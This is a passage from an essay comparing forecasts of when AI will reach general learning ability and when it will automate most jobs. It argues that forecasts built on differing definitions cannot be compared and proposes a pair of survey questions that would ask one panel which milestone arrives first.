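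| "First general AI system" (Metaculus) | Cognitive, with one manual test | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Functional, every task | December 2024 | 2042 |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Functional, every non-physical occupation | April to May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Full automation of labor (AI Impacts) | Functional, every occupation | December 2024 | 2098 |

None of these definitions is metaphysical, because nobody could say when a forecast about a machine's understanding had come true.

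Apart from the forecast for a single occupation, every cognitive definition in the table has an earlier date than every functional one. The functional questions cover every task or occupation, while Metaculus requires only a Turing test and a few exams. If the functional questions had covered half of all jobs, and the cognitive ones had required learning any trade as fast as a person does, the order might have been reversed. The dates therefore don't establish that forecasters expect general intelligence decades before the automation of jobs, the opposite of what Miessler predicted. Aguilera Briones describes three well-known measures of AGI as three different quantities rather than three estimates of one, and the same is true of the rows in this table.

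The forecasts in these rows also come from different people. In an Anthropic survey, *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Among American adults, 39 percent thought so, compared with 91 percent of Anthropic's staff. If two groups can differ this much on one question, the differences between rows may have little to do with definitions. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with the same training, data and employer often reach very different conclusions about dates.

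Forecasters' track records could help decide whose dates deserve more weight. No AGI forecast has been settled yet, but forecasts of the past 18 months of AI progress can be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds that superforecasters, who have the best record on world events, underestimated this progress, as did the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to suspect that the late dates in the table are too late. It is weaker evidence about jobs, because AI's test scores have risen much faster than its ability to complete paid work.

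Even one person's median dates needn't show which event that person expects first. Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely.

| | AI can do most current jobs | AI can learn new work as people do | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems succeed early | 2032 | 2034 | Jobs |
| Progress is slow | 2055 | 2060 | Jobs |
| General learning arrives early but stays expensive | 2070 | 2033 | Learning |
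| Median date | 2055 | 2034 | |

This forecaster thinks job automation is twice as likely as learning to come first, but gives learning a median date 21 years earlier. If researchers collected only the dates, they would wrongly conclude that the forecaster expects learning to come first.

The 2027 forecast also raises the possibility that software could replace AI researchers, a functional success in one occupation, and then might invent systems that learn as people do before anyone had automated most other jobs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, separates automating AI research from doing all digital tasks for this sort of reason, and complains that forecasters are dating different milestones. He also reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. In 2025 Patel gave only even odds that AI would be able to learn any white-collar job by 2032. Superintelligence is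 the more demanding milestone, so Patel now presumably expects AI to reach the easier one sooner too.

### Surveys that ask the same people about both

Sacher and colleagues come closer to a useful comparison because they also asked people about their own jobs. Only 5 percent of American workers expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with more than half of Anthropic's staff. Many Americans therefore seem to expect AI to be capable of winning a Nobel Prize without being able to do their job.

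That doesn't mean they expect general intelligence before automation. A system can make a great discovery without being general, as AlphaFold did, and its makers received a share of a Nobel Prize for it. People may also think their own job is unusually hard to automate, just as most drivers think they are better than average.

In another 2026 survey, respondents forecast employment assuming a given level of AI capability. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes the study, which surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters. In its "rapid" scenario, AI does years of research in days and shows as much initiative as a chief executive. The economists gave this a 14 percent chance by 2030. Even in that scenario, they expected 59.3 percent of American adults to be in the labor force, down from 61.9 percent.

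This design is better than asking for two separate dates, because everyone has to imagine the same AI. But the answers are about employment, which also depends on adoption, wages and people's plans to retire. An economist could believe this AI would be capable of nearly every job and still expect most people to be working in 2030.

### A pair of questions for one panel

To learn which milestone forecasters expect first, someone would have to put both to the same people, with the same instructions, and then ask about the order. The pair could be:

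1. In what year will AI systems first be able to do the jobs that more than half of American workers held in May 2025, at least as well as a typical worker and for no more than that worker's 2025 pay, adjusted for inflation? Any number of separate systems and robots may share the work, and it doesn't matter whether employers use them.
2. In what year will a single AI system first be able to learn most occupations that its developers kept out of its training, about as fast as a human newcomer with the same manuals and supervision?

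After giving both dates, each panelist would divide 100 percent probability among four outcomes: most jobs are automated first, general learning arrives first, both happen in the same year, or neither happens before 2100. In the three-futures example, the forecaster would put 67 percent on job automation coming first and 33 percent on general learning coming first, so the misleading medians would no longer matter.

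Independent testers would determine the answers, so panelists wouldn't be predicting each other's opinions. For the question about jobs, the testers would choose a few hundred workers at random and try the systems on each worker's actual duties for six months. For the question about learning, they would extend the ship-chartering test to 20 randomly chosen occupations.

To guard against the problems that affected earlier surveys, the survey should show half the panel the question about learning first. Half would give probabilities for fixed years instead of naming years. A separate group would answer both questions for non-physical work only, because a forecast that learning comes first might otherwise reflect only an expectation that robots will improve slowly. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting intermediate milestones, so the panel could also predict the outcome of a trial with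 five occupations by the end of 2028. The results would give these forecasters a track record before anyone had to rely on their later dates.

The order of arrival still wouldn't show whether jobs require general learning. Machines might learn as people do by 2035 and take over most jobs in 2040, even if narrow systems could have done the same jobs by 2045. Sarma and colleagues also want more conditional questions, and one would address the requirement directly: if no AI system passes the learning test before 2100, how likely is it that AI will be able to do most 2025 jobs by then? Someone who accepts Patel's argument should give a probability near zero, while someone who accepts Drexler's could give a high one.
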